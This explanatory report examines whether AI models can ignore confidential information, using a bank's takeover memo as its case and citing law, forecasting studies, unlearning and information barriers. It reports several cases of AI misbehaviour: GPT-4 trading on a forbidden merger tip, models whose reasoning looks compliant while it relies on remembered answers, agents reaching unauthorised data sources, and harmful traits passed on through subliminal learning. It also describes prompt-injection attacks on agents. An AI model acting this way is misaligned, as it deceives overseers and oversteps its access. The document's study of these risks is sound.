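In the Federal Circuit's *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), Deutsche Bank wanted its opponent's lawyers barred from related patent work during the case and for a period afterwards. The judges accepted that even honest lawyers might need such a bar. They quoted *FTC v. Exxon Corp.* (1980), where the D.C. Circuit wrote that it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information once learned". The D.C. Circuit had stopped Exxon's lawyers from also advising a business that Exxon had bought and might be forced to sell.

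The Federal Circuit didn't want to bar every lawyer. A lawyer who only files paperwork poses little risk, much less than one who decides what a patent should claim. A judge must also weigh the risk against the harm to a client of losing its lawyer.

The inevitable-disclosure doctrine applies similar reasoning to employees who change jobs. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business until Quaker, the maker of Gatorade, hired him in 1994. He knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans for 1995. He had agreed not to disclose other companies' secrets, and he promised to consult Quaker's lawyers if a decision might involve PepsiCo's information.

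The Seventh Circuit nevertheless upheld an order keeping Redmond out of the new job through May 1995. It held that PepsiCo could win by showing that the job would inevitably lead him to rely on its secrets. The doctrine is called inevitable disclosure, but the main worry was use, since Redmond's knowledge could help Quaker anticipate PepsiCo's moves even if he never told anyone the plans. Taking a similar job at a competitor isn't enough by itself to justify such an order, but the trial judge also distrusted Redmond, who had misled PepsiCo about Quaker's offer. The judge noted that Redmond's own word would be the only practical way to verify that he wasn't using the secrets.

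Courts are more trusting of jurors. In *Samia v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court relied on a general presumption that jurors follow their instructions. It allowed prosecutors to use one defendant's confession, edited so that it didn't directly identify another, because the trial judge had told the jury to consider it only against the man who confessed. Many lawyers doubt the presumption. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes Justice Robert Jackson, who in 1949 called a similar assumption "unmitigated fiction".

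Experiments mostly support the doubters. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts, and a small but consistent effect remained when they were told to disregard it. Jurors may comply better if the judge explains why they should ignore the evidence.

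An instruction to ignore information can also backfire. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes a 1950s experiment in which mock jurors heard that the defendant was insured. Those told to disregard this awarded more money than those who heard it without any objection. One explanation is that trying to suppress a thought draws attention to it.

In their own experiment with 624 people, an instruction to disregard a defendant's old conviction did not significantly change verdicts. But hearing about the conviction did not significantly change them either, so there may have been no effect for the instruction to remove.

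The law seems to treat lawyers and jurors differently more because jurors are harder to replace than because of psychology. A company can usually hire another lawyer, but replacing a jury means starting the trial again.

### Forecasting events the model already knows

Some researchers who test models' forecasts on past events try to stop a model from using what it already knows about those events by telling it to use only information from before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether this works.

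Researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these, 201 were settled before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models had probably seen the answers in training. The other 276 were settled after the latest cutoff, so no model could have seen the answers. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, when none of the questions had been settled. A model that followed this instruction perfectly should do about equally well on both groups.

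The models answered with probabilities, which the researchers graded with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups of questions, so the models kept about half of their advantage on events they could remember. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for geopolitical ones. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

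The later questions don't seem to have been much harder, since human forecasters on Metaculus had similar early scores on the two groups (0.232 and 0.243). A comparison of two models also suggests that memory played a role. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's around the end of that year. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek did better than GPT-5.1 (0.136 against 0.204). DeepSeek wasn't a better forecaster in general, since it did slightly worse on questions whose answers neither model could know (0.23 against 0.21). Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own training cutoff.

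The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the problem. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and repeated the instruction, an automated check found no forbidden information in more than 98% of the explanations, yet the models still did better on events they could remember. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, noting that such ceasefires are rare. A forecaster who didn't know the outcome could have given the same number and the same explanation. The evidence of leaked knowledge comes from averaging over many questions, so a reviewer can't expect to find it in a single rationale for buying Birch.

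Even if the instruction had closed the whole gap, this wouldn't prove the models had ignored what they knew. Suppose a model remembers that an event happened and answers 50% to seem ignorant. It scores 0.25, the same as a forecaster with no idea, even though its memory determined the answer. The 48% measures how much of their advantage the models lost, which may differ from how much less their knowledge affected their answers.

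### Direct questions and indirect consequences

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested the same kind of instruction on three types of question. The table gives an example of each type and the average success rate of DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o.

| Type of question | Example | Pretended cutoff | Expected answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fact | Who is the US president? | 2022 | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
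| Word meaning | What does "TikTok" mean? | About 2010 | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| Consequence of a later event | In which year are the Tokyo Olympics held? | 2018 | 2020, as originally planned | 19.2% |

The last question doesn't mention the pandemic that delayed the Games to 2021, but a model has to ignore both the pandemic and its consequences.

If an employee asks "Who is about to buy Birch?", a model told to ignore the takeover memo may well reply that it doesn't know. But if she asks what Birch shares will be worth in six months, or which shares to recommend, the takeover affects the answer even though the question doesn't mention it. A bank that tests its instruction only by asking for the secret therefore checks only the easiest case.

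The 19.2% figure depends heavily on how the researchers measured success. For facts and consequences, they offered the model two answers and counted a success if the instruction made it switch from one to the other. A model that already answered "2020" without the instruction could not switch to that answer, so it would apparently count as a failure.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, repeated the test using only questions that every model answered correctly without the instruction. With the same basic prompt as the original study, GPT-4o changed its answer on 57% of the consequence questions, compared with 14% in that study. Their choice of questions may explain much of the difference.

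### Better instructions

Asai and colleagues also tried to improve the instruction by having the model write one or two short statements before answering. In "self-recall", the model restates its pretended cutoff. In "question-recall", it gives relevant facts that were known by then, with their dates. For the Olympics question, it might write that its knowledge ends in 2018 and that Tokyo won the right to host the 2020 Games in 2013.

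The measure for the consequence questions was stricter, because the model had to choose the right answer for the pretended date instead of merely changing its answer. Using both statements, with self-recall first, raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 66%, Llama 3.3 70B's from 39% to 59%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 62% to 70%.

The researchers also asked Llama whether 900 historical events had occurred, using pretend knowledge cutoffs up to nine years before each event. Success rose from 72% to about 90%. Llama had correctly dated every event beforehand, so the remaining failures weren't due to missing knowledge.

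The bank could adapt this method by having its model restate the restriction and list the public facts about Birch before making a recommendation. This would take almost no effort and would probably help. But even the best of these prompts failed on about 30% or more of the consequence questions, depending on the model.

A date is also a clearer rule than the bank's instruction. A model only needs to know that the pandemic began after 2018 to ignore it, but to ignore the memo it has to work out which of its conclusions depend on the memo. Models' poor self-reports suggest that they often can't do this.

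### Do reasoning models comply better?

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, follow instructions to ignore what they know better than other models do. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, reasoning models did far better on consequence questions. DeepSeek-R1 switched its answer 70–72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48–53%, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o did so at most about 20% of the time. Li and colleagues found the opposite. After the instruction, their three reasoning models still scored 0.086 better on questions they could remember, compared with 0.064 for the six other models.

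The two studies measure different things. Suppose an event happened, and a model that remembers it would normally give it a 98% chance. When told to ignore what it knows, the model gives 45%, but a forecaster who didn't know the outcome would have given 20%. On a yes-or-no test, this counts as a success because the model's answer has changed from "yes" to "no". But the model's Brier score is 0.30, compared with 0.64 for the forecaster, and lower is better, so the model still benefits from its memory.

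How hard it is to set aside later knowledge also depends on the question. A model that knows the 2020 Olympics were delayed to 2021 can still work out that someone in 2018 would have expected them in 2020, since the Games normally take place every four years. Whether two countries will agree to a ceasefire has no such standard answer, so the model has to guess how uncertain it would have been without knowing the outcome, which is much harder.

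Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that training rewards reasoning models both for correct answers and for reasoning that appears to follow the rules. This could teach them to reach the remembered answer through reasoning that looks legitimate. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The reasoning models may also have remembered more outcomes, and so had more to suppress.

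Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step isn't a reliable substitute for a better instruction. In tests by Asai and colleagues, it cut GPT-4o's success rate on consequence questions from 51% to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. But it helped Llama with the direct questions about historical events. Li and colleagues found that it made little difference once the models had been told to ignore later knowledge.

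The Brier-score test is closer to the bank's problem, because a trade can depend on the model's confidence as well as its recommendation. If the memo raises the model's confidence in Birch from 55% to 70%, the bank may buy more shares even though the recommendation is still "buy".

### Secrets marked as confidential

These studies used well-known public facts, so their success rates don't show how well a model would ignore the Birch memo. A model may have read about an election in thousands of documents but about the takeover in only one, which could make the takeover easier to ignore. Developers also train models to respect confidentiality, whereas *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* suggests that models may never have been trained to pretend they have an earlier cutoff. However, a memo in the prompt may be harder to ignore than a fact the model only partly remembers from training.

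Some experiments use secrets that the model is told to protect. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. The stories contained clues to the word. When the models were given a stronger instruction to avoid any related themes or images, their stories moved away from the word's meaning instead. For example, one model told to hide "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture. A guesser who knew that the writer might be avoiding the secret could partly recover it.

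Fairoze and colleagues found similar traces of secret numbers, even though one version of their instructions forbade models to paraphrase the number, encode it, or confirm guesses about it.

The bank's model could overreact in the same way. If the bank tells it firmly to avoid anything connected with the takeover, it may stop recommending Birch even when the public evidence supports doing so. A client who noticed that Birch had disappeared from the model's recommendations might guess why.

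These experiments mainly test whether a model reveals a secret, while the bank also needs to know whether the secret affects a decision. The Apollo experiment is closer to the bank's problem, because GPT-4 sometimes traded on the merger tip despite a warning that this was not allowed. But GPT-4 might have been able to ignore the tip and not done so. A model that tries to ignore a tip and fails has a different problem. If the bank rewards its model for obeying or punishes it for disobeying, it might fix disobedience but not this inability.

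In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to ignore a person's race and gender when making a decision, or to decide as if they didn't know those details. The models could also call a fresh copy of themselves and give it a version of the case without the details, so the copy couldn't use them.

Even when told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called a copy only 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 24%. So the bank would do better to have its software remove the memo every time than to leave the choice to the model. In version C, a fresh copy wouldn't help, because it has the same weights, which store information from the memo.

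None of these experiments measures how much a confidential memo still shifts a model's investment recommendations after the model has been told to ignore it. The bank would have to test this itself.

### When an instruction is the only safeguard

The bank can add a third condition to the removal test, in which the model is given the memo and told to ignore it. Suppose the model recommends Birch in 40% of 500 runs without the memo, 92% of 500 runs with the memo alone, and 65% of 500 runs with both the memo and the instruction. The memo alone raises the rate by 52 percentage points, and the instruction removes 27 of those, or about half the effect. By the bounds used earlier, there is still at least a 38% chance that the memo was necessary for any one Birch recommendation made under the instruction.

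If the third figure were 40%, the instruction might have worked, or opposite effects might have cancelled out. The bank should repeat the test with companies whose public prospects are much better or worse than Birch's. It should also vary the wording of the instruction, since small changes in wording affected the results in the studies of pretended cutoffs.

Under a possession or awareness standard, the trade would still count as trading on the memo even if the instruction completely stopped the model from using it. Under a use standard, the instruction is some evidence that the bank didn't intend to trade on the memo. That evidence would be much weaker if the bank's own tests had shown that the model often used the memo anyway, and a prosecutor might then argue that relying on the instruction was reckless.

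The bank would also have a harder time than a court justifying its reliance on an instruction. A court can't give jurors a fresh memory of the trial, and a client may badly need one particular lawyer. In versions A and B, the bank can usually start a new session without access to the memo. In version C, it would have to use a model that was never trained on the memo or try to remove the information from the weights.

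## Separating models from confidential information

A bank normally tries to keep a trader from seeing a merger memo, rather than letting her read it and asking her to ignore it. It does this with an information barrier, which is a set of rules, permissions and records that keep confidential information away from the people who make decisions. A bank can use such barriers for models too. But a model can also get confidential information from its memory or its weights, which barriers built for people don't cover.

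### How banks and law firms separate people

A large bank divides its staff into a private side, which advises clients on deals, and a public side, which trades and publishes research. Even on the private side, people can open only the files they need. A banker working on the Birch takeover can read the memo, but a banker on another deal can't.

A compliance team, often known as the control room, keeps two lists. The watch list is secret. When the deal team starts work on Birch, the control room adds the company to this list and watches for suspicious trades in its shares, while the traders carry on as usual. Staff can see the restricted list, and they may not trade in the companies on it or publish research on them. The timing of additions to the restricted list matters, because a trader who sees Birch on it may guess that a bid is coming.

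Sometimes the deal team needs help from someone on the public side, such as an analyst who knows Birch's factories. The control room then approves the crossing, records the date and tells the analyst what she may no longer do. She can't return to her normal work on Birch until the information is public or out of date.

Law firms use screens for lawyers with conflicts of interest. If a lawyer joins a firm that is suing her former client, the firm can bar her from the case and its files. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, it must also notify the former client and give her no share of the fee. Unlike the bank's barrier, which withholds confidential information from the decision-maker, the law firm's screen excludes someone who already has the information from the decision. Both approaches have counterparts for models.

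| For people | For a model |
|---|---|
| Separate teams | Separate sessions, document stores, memories and weights |
| Need-to-know permissions | The software gives the agent only the files for its current task |
| Watch list | Compliance software silently flags the agent's orders in Birch |
| Restricted list | The order system rejects orders in Birch, and the list stays out of the prompt |
| Supervised crossing | Someone approves and logs the agent's access, then ends the session and deletes its notes |
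| Screen | A session that has received the memo loses its trading tools |

### The duty to have a barrier

In the United States, barriers are a legal duty as well as a precaution. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires brokers and dealers to have and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of MNPI. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act requires the same of firms that manage other people's money. Michael and colleagues point out that a firm can breach these duties even if nobody trades on the information, and they think this may be a more direct risk for firms with AI tools than an insider-trading charge. The policies need only be reasonable, but courts judge reasonableness partly by industry practice, which is not yet settled for AI.

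The SEC's case against Virtu was about access to customers' trading information. Virtu Americas executed orders for large investors and also traded for itself, and it told customers that it kept the two businesses apart. The SEC (2023) alleged that for about fifteen months from January 2018, practically anyone at the firm could open a database of customers' completed trades with one of two generic usernames and passwords, which employees widely shared. A trader could have seen that a customer had been placing large orders all day, guessed that the customer would continue the next day, and traded first.

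Virtu replied that the data had only been "hypothetically accessible" to more employees than intended, and that it had itself disclosed the problem during a routine examination (quoted in Sidley Austin's *US SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023)). The case ended on 2 December 2025, when the court entered a final judgment that Virtu Americas had accepted without admitting or denying the allegations. The judgment imposes a $2.5 million penalty and a permanent injunction against violating section 15(g) (SEC, *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025)). The National Law Review notes that the SEC dropped its other claims, including fraud claims that had survived a motion to dismiss.

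Because the case settled, no court decided whether Virtu's controls were unreasonable. But the one claim that led to a penalty didn't require proof that any trader had looked at the data. A bank whose trading agent could have opened the Birch memo is in a similar position, even if the log shows that it didn't. Agents often run under service accounts, which are logins for software. If several agents share one, it works like Virtu's generic password, and the bank can't tell from the log which agent opened a file or for whom.

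### When a firm counts as not having used what it knew

Barriers also give firms a defence. Under Rule 10b5-1(c)(2), a firm's trade is not "on the basis of" MNPI if the firm proves that the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information and that the firm had reasonable policies to prevent such individuals from trading illegally. The tender-offer rule, 14e-3, has a similar exception. So the bank's deal team can have the Birch memo while its traders lawfully buy Birch shares.

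Article 9(1) of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation has a comparable defence with stricter wording. Possession alone doesn't mean that a firm used inside information if its arrangements effectively ensured that neither the natural person who made the trading decision nor any other natural person who may have influenced it had the information. The firm must also not have encouraged or influenced the person who traded.

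Both defences refer to human beings, so they are awkward to apply to an agent. Suppose the agent reads the memo and recommends Birch, and a trader who has never seen the memo approves the order. On a literal reading, this meets the American rule's first condition, because the individual who made the decision was unaware of the information. Under the EU defence, the agent influenced the decision but isn't a natural person.

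It would be strange if this cleared the bank, since the memo may have caused the trade. The bank would probably fail on the other conditions. A policy that keeps traders out of the deal folder but lets their agent read it is hardly reasonable, and a European court could find that the bank itself influenced the trader through its agent. If no human approved the order, the bank can't point to an unaware individual who made the decision. No court seems to have dealt with either case. A cautious bank should assume that the defence fails if its agent had the memo.

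### The Brewer-Nash model

In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash turned the information barrier into a rule that a computer can enforce. Under their rule, the files a person may open depend on which files she has already opened, whereas ordinary permissions give each person a fixed list.

Each confidential document belongs to one company's data set, and each company belongs to a conflict class, a group of companies whose secrets shouldn't mix, such as direct competitors. The computer keeps a history for every reader and follows these steps:

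1. Start with an empty history.
2. When the reader asks to read company c's data, refuse if the history contains a different company from c's conflict class. Otherwise allow it and add c to the history.
3. When the reader asks to write to company c's data set, refuse if step 2 would refuse her access to c, or if the history contains any company other than c. Otherwise allow it.
4. Allow everyone to read public information, and don't record it in the history.

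For example, Birch and Rowan are competing timber companies in one conflict class, and Cedar is an airline in another. Two agents, P and Q, make the following requests.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| P reads Birch's file | Allowed | P's history is empty |
| P reads Cedar's file | Allowed | Cedar doesn't conflict with Birch |
| P reads Rowan's file | Refused | P has read Birch's file |
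| P writes a note in Cedar's folder | Refused | The note could contain Birch's secrets |
| Q reads Rowan's file | Allowed | Q's history is empty |
| Q reads Cedar's folder | Allowed | Cedar doesn't conflict with Rowan |

The refused note shows why the model needs a rule about writing. If P had saved it, Q would have found it in Cedar's folder. Birch's secrets would then have reached an agent working for Birch's competitor, even though Q never opened Birch's file.

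The bank can adapt the model to its problem, which isn't quite a conflict between two clients, by treating permission to trade Birch shares as another data set in Birch's conflict class. An agent that has read the memo then can't place an order for Birch shares, and an agent that trades them can't open the memo. To prevent trades in Birch's competitors as well, the bank would put permission to trade their shares in the same class.

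The writing rule is so strict that someone who has read two companies' files can't save anything in either company's folder. What a human adviser has read can restrict her for years, whereas a model can start a new session with an empty history. But the model has this advantage only if the bank applies the rule to each session rather than to each user or product, and if nothing from earlier sessions remains in the agent's memory or weights.

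### Shared stores and memory

Many workplace assistants instead rely on the user's permissions. If a trader isn't allowed to open the memo, the assistant won't open it for her. In version B, this fails as soon as agents share a store or memory.

Suppose that on Monday a banker on the deal team asks the assistant to summarise the memo. She has permission, so it does, and it saves the note "Elm to bid for Birch on Thursday" to its shared memory. On Tuesday a trader asks for share ideas. The assistant searches its memory, finds the note and recommends Birch without opening the memo. Both users stayed within their permissions, and the log records no forbidden access to the memo.

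The Brewer-Nash rule would have stopped the assistant from writing the note where traders' sessions could read it. The bank could give each deal its own memory, or have the software label each note with the restrictions on everything that was in the assistant's context when it wrote the note. Labels allow more sharing, but they spread quickly. If the assistant books a lunch while the memo is in its context, the booking becomes restricted, and someone has to review it before anyone else can see it. Search indexes and saved summaries need the same treatment, because they can reveal the contents of files that a user can't open.

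Permissions also have to control what the agent can reach, not just what it is supposed to use. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave web agents forms to fill in, such as a job application or a product return. The user supplied a document with everything the agent needed except one item that the website requested. That item was in a source the agent could reach but the user hadn't authorised, such as a calendar or the user's account. The agents often went looking for it instead of leaving the field blank, and picked up other private details in the process.

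Across three agent systems and six models, agents disclosed unauthorised information in about 37% of cases on average. When explicitly told to use only authorised sources, they completed only 30% of tasks and still disclosed unauthorised information in 77% of the ones they completed. A program that checked each field just before submission removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without reducing the completion rate further.

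That check is a good defence against disclosure, but it comes too late to prevent use because the private information is already in the agent's context. The bank has to block the trading agent's access to the deal folder to keep the memo from affecting an order.

### Training on both sides' documents

If the bank fine-tunes one model on documents from both the private and the public side, the weights carry private information across the barrier. Every session runs on the same weights, and access to them can't be restricted document by document, so the software can't exclude what the model learned from the memo when the user is a trader. In Brewer-Nash terms, every new session counts as having already read all the training data.

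Law firms have the same problem with tools that learn from what lawyers enter. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee warned that such a tool can expose one client's information to another even if only one firm uses it. For example, a lawyer might enter details of her case, and the tool might later include them in an answer to a colleague, who passes them on without knowing where they came from. The committee concluded that lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into such a tool. It said a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough, because the client has to understand the particular risks.

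Consent protects the client's right to choose, but it doesn't stop the tool from using the information. It also doesn't limit what a model learns, whereas a settlement with the software company RealPage does.

#### The RealPage settlement

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice alleged that RealPage used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. This antitrust case was about competitors aligning their prices rather than trading on secrets, but the settlement sets different rules for model training and for runtime operation, in which the software recommends a rent for a particular flat.

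At runtime, RealPage's software may generally use only public data and the property owner's own data. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of its own data and its owner has no comparable building, the software may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also make limited use of survey data from before 30 September 2024.

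The training rules are looser. RealPage may train on other landlords' data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in force. Existing models may not account for geographic differences within a state, and new ones may not account for any within the country. Under the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage may use other landlords' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after the landlord has approved a renewal offer. RealPage must retrain any model whose training data broke these rules.

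A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline but preliminary in its summary. Either way, RealPage had agreed to follow the terms while final approval was pending. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV reports that North Carolina's own case continues.

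The distinction makes sense for rents. At runtime, a competitor's data could reveal the rents it is charging this week. Year-old data from thousands of leases mostly teach a model general patterns, such as how tenants respond to an increase. A takeover plan is different because it is one valuable fact, and age alone doesn't make it harmless. If the negotiations last 14 months, a 12-month rule would let the bank train on a plan that is still secret. A better rule would keep deal papers out of training until the bid is public, then require someone to check them for other confidential information. The papers for an abandoned deal might have to stay out permanently.

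The Department of Justice hasn't adopted the looser training rule for everyone. In July 2026 it proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 rental homes and has its own pricing software. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that the settlement would bar that software from using outsiders' nonpublic data of any age, even in training. The settlement would also bar it from combining rent and occupancy data from properties with different owners. But the *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would still let Willow Bridge use other companies' software that meets the RealPage terms. These settlements are negotiated compromises, so a bank can't rely on them as an official view of what is safe to put in a model's weights.

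### Separate models, adapters and modules

The surest design is to run separate models. The deal team has one, the traders have another, and nothing from the deal team enters the trading model's training data, store or memory. The trading model then can't have learned the takeover plan from the memo. Clean-room development works similarly, in that the engineers who build the product have never seen the rival's secret. The bank also has to restrict who can query each model. Michael and colleagues warn that employees on one side of the barrier might be able to query a model on the other.

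Separation takes more storage as the number of deals grows, because each deal's information must be kept from the teams on other deals as well as from the traders. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so separate copies for 40 deals would take up about 560 gigabytes.

Adapters are a cheaper way to keep training separate. Instead of changing the original weights, the bank freezes them and trains a small addition for each deal. In the most common method, LoRA, each large table of weights W becomes

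W′ = W + B × A

where B and A are two much thinner tables, and training changes only these. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a thickness of 16, B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. At that rate, the bank could store the original model and adapters for 40 deals in under 20 gigabytes.

When the Birch adapter isn't loaded, the model has exactly the weights it had before the bank trained on the memo. This separation depends on the software loading the right adapter for each session. It is lost if an engineer permanently adds the Birch adapter to the shared weights, which is a common way to make a model run faster.

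Separately trained adapters may not work well together, which is a problem if a banker is entitled to use material from five deals at once. *FlexOlmo* (2025), by Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, describes a model designed for such combinations. It is a mixture of experts, which means it contains several alternative modules and a router that selects which of them process each token. Each data owner trains a module on its own data, alongside a frozen module trained on public data. The frozen module gives the others a common reference point, so they can work together without having been trained together. The operator can leave out any module that a user isn't allowed to use.

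The researchers tested models with up to 37 billion weights on 31 tasks. Adding the separately trained modules improved on the public model by 41% on average, so the data were still useful when kept apart. If the operator leaves out a module and its entry in the router, no trace of its data remains in the model, unless someone trained the parts together after combining them.

This design would also make version C much easier to investigate. The bank could run the model with and without the module that contains the memo and compare the recommendations, instead of retraining dozens of models. The comparison would measure the effect of everything in that module, so the bank should give each deal its own module. If an email about the takeover got into another team's module, the model would still contain the secret after the bank switched off the first module.

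The main drawback is that the bank has to decide on the boundaries before training. Neither adapters nor modules can separate information in a model that has already learned from both sides' documents together.

### Filters between agents

Sometimes the two sides have to communicate. The deal team's agent may need to arrange a meeting through an assistant that also works for the traders. The bank can put a filter between them that lets through only what the task requires.

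In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues built two such filters for a personal assistant that deals with outside agents. One converts incoming messages into a fixed form, so a hotel's message becomes a room type, a price and a date. A program with no language model checks each entry against the permitted values. The form has no field for anything else, such as a hidden instruction. The other filter makes the user's data less specific before the assistant receives it, so that a home address might become "the Paris area".

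In tests on 864 attacks covering travel, property and insurance, this filter reduced the share that extracted private information from 84% to 10%, and the share that manipulated the assistant's behaviour from 60% to 3%. The assistant, which ran on GPT-5, completed its tasks about as well as before, or better. A 10% success rate for privacy attacks would still be too high for a bank that relied on the filter alone.

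A filter on an agent's outgoing messages also can't guarantee that those messages are independent of what the agent knows. Suppose a research agent has read the memo and is allowed to send the trading agent only the name of one of 500 companies and a rating of buy, hold or sell. The message "Birch: buy" fits this form and contains no secret text, but the memo may still have determined it. The filter has to screen what the agent making the recommendation receives, as the filter for personal data does. For example, an agent that receives only the date and size of a meeting can book a room without learning which company is buying which.

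| Design | What it guarantees if set up correctly | What it doesn't cover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | The trading model has learned nothing from the deal team's files | Employees or notes that cross between the models | A full model for each group |
| Separate adapters | Without the adapter, the weights are the same as before training on the deal | Loading or merging the wrong adapter | Managing many adapters, which may not combine well |
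| Modules that can be switched off | Without the module, nothing learned from its data remains | Copies of the secret in other modules | A larger model, and boundaries set before training |
| Filters between agents | Messages contain only permitted kinds of content | A permitted message that depends on the secret | Rules for each task, and some lost detail |

### Transfer from one model to another

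Even separate models can affect each other if one learns from the other's output. To save money, for instance, a bank might have its deal model write practice exercises for its trading model. An experiment by Cloud, Le and colleagues in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) suggests that removing every mention of a deal from the exercises may not be enough protection.

Researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

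The explanation is mathematical and applies when both models start from the same weights. Suppose the first model's weights have moved from that starting point by a small amount Δ. The second model takes one small training step, of size η, towards the first model's outputs. If J describes how the outputs change with the weights, and training minimises the squared difference between the outputs, the second model's weights move by approximately

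step = η × Jᵀ × J × Δ

How far this step goes in the direction of Δ depends on η × ‖J × Δ‖², which can't be negative. The second model therefore moves towards the first or, at worst, at right angles to that direction, whatever the exercises are about. By imitating the first model's numbers, it can also pick up the first model's other traits. The result covers only one small step, but it fits the experiments, in which the transfer mostly disappeared when the two models came from different original models.

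It isn't clear how far this applies to a takeover plan. The language-model experiments transferred general tendencies, such as a liking for owls, rather than specific facts, such as an offer price of $41.35. But a transferred tendency could be enough to cause the bank a problem. A deal model that has learned the memo might favour Birch's shares, and that preference might transfer to another model as the liking for owls did, though nobody seems to have tested this.

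Until someone does, the bank should treat everything its deal model writes as private-side material and keep it out of the trading model's training data, even if a reviewer finds nothing confidential in it. If the bank needs practice exercises, it can use a model that was never trained on deal papers to write them.

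## Removing information from a trained model

If the Birch memo is in the fine-tuned weights, the bank can go back to the version from before fine-tuning and train it again without the memo. This is usually the best solution, since it takes 5 hours on 8 chips. A developer that pretrained a model on the memo would have to repeat weeks or months of work. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result by changing the existing model.

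### Exact and approximate unlearning

The standard of comparison is a model retrained without the unwanted data. Because training is partly random, the definitions compare probabilities instead of single models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact if

distribution of unlearned models = distribution of retrained models

Any particular set of weights is then as likely to result from unlearning as from retraining. Large models rarely meet this standard.

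Approximate unlearning only requires the two distributions to be close. A common measure comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much one person's data can affect a result. It uses two numbers, ε and δ, and requires for every set S of possible models that

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

P(retrained model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in S) + δ

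If ε and δ are both 0, the unlearning is exact. The same limits apply to anything the models do. Suppose retrained models would recommend Birch in 30% of runs on average. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, unlearned models must recommend it in 27% to 33% of runs. With ε = 2 and the same δ, the range is 4% to 91%, which is almost no guarantee. A bank that buys "certified" unlearning should ask for the values of ε and δ.

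Few language models come with such a certificate. According to *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026), the guarantees usually depend on extra assumptions and on adding noise, which can make large models perform worse. Most developers use methods with no proven limit on the gap and evaluate them with tests.

### Hiding information without removing it

Many methods described as unlearning have an easier aim, which is to stop the model from revealing the information. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, write this aim as

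P(answer reveals secret k, given question x) ≤ ε, for every x and k

while the model's other abilities stay about the same. Here ε is simply the probability of a leak that the developer will tolerate.

The CURE system doesn't change the model's original weights. The model drafts an answer, and the software searches a list of secrets for those most relevant to the draft. An adapter then checks the draft for leaks and rewrites it if necessary. In a test with indirect questions about invented authors, CURE reduced leakage by 69%. A method that disturbs the model's internal activity reduced it by 7%, and one that screens the questions reduced it by 11%.

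Even if this filter worked perfectly, it would let through the recommendation "Buy Birch" when the memo had caused it, as the filters between agents would. To block the takeover plan, the filter also needs the plan on its list, so the bank would be keeping the secret in a searchable store.

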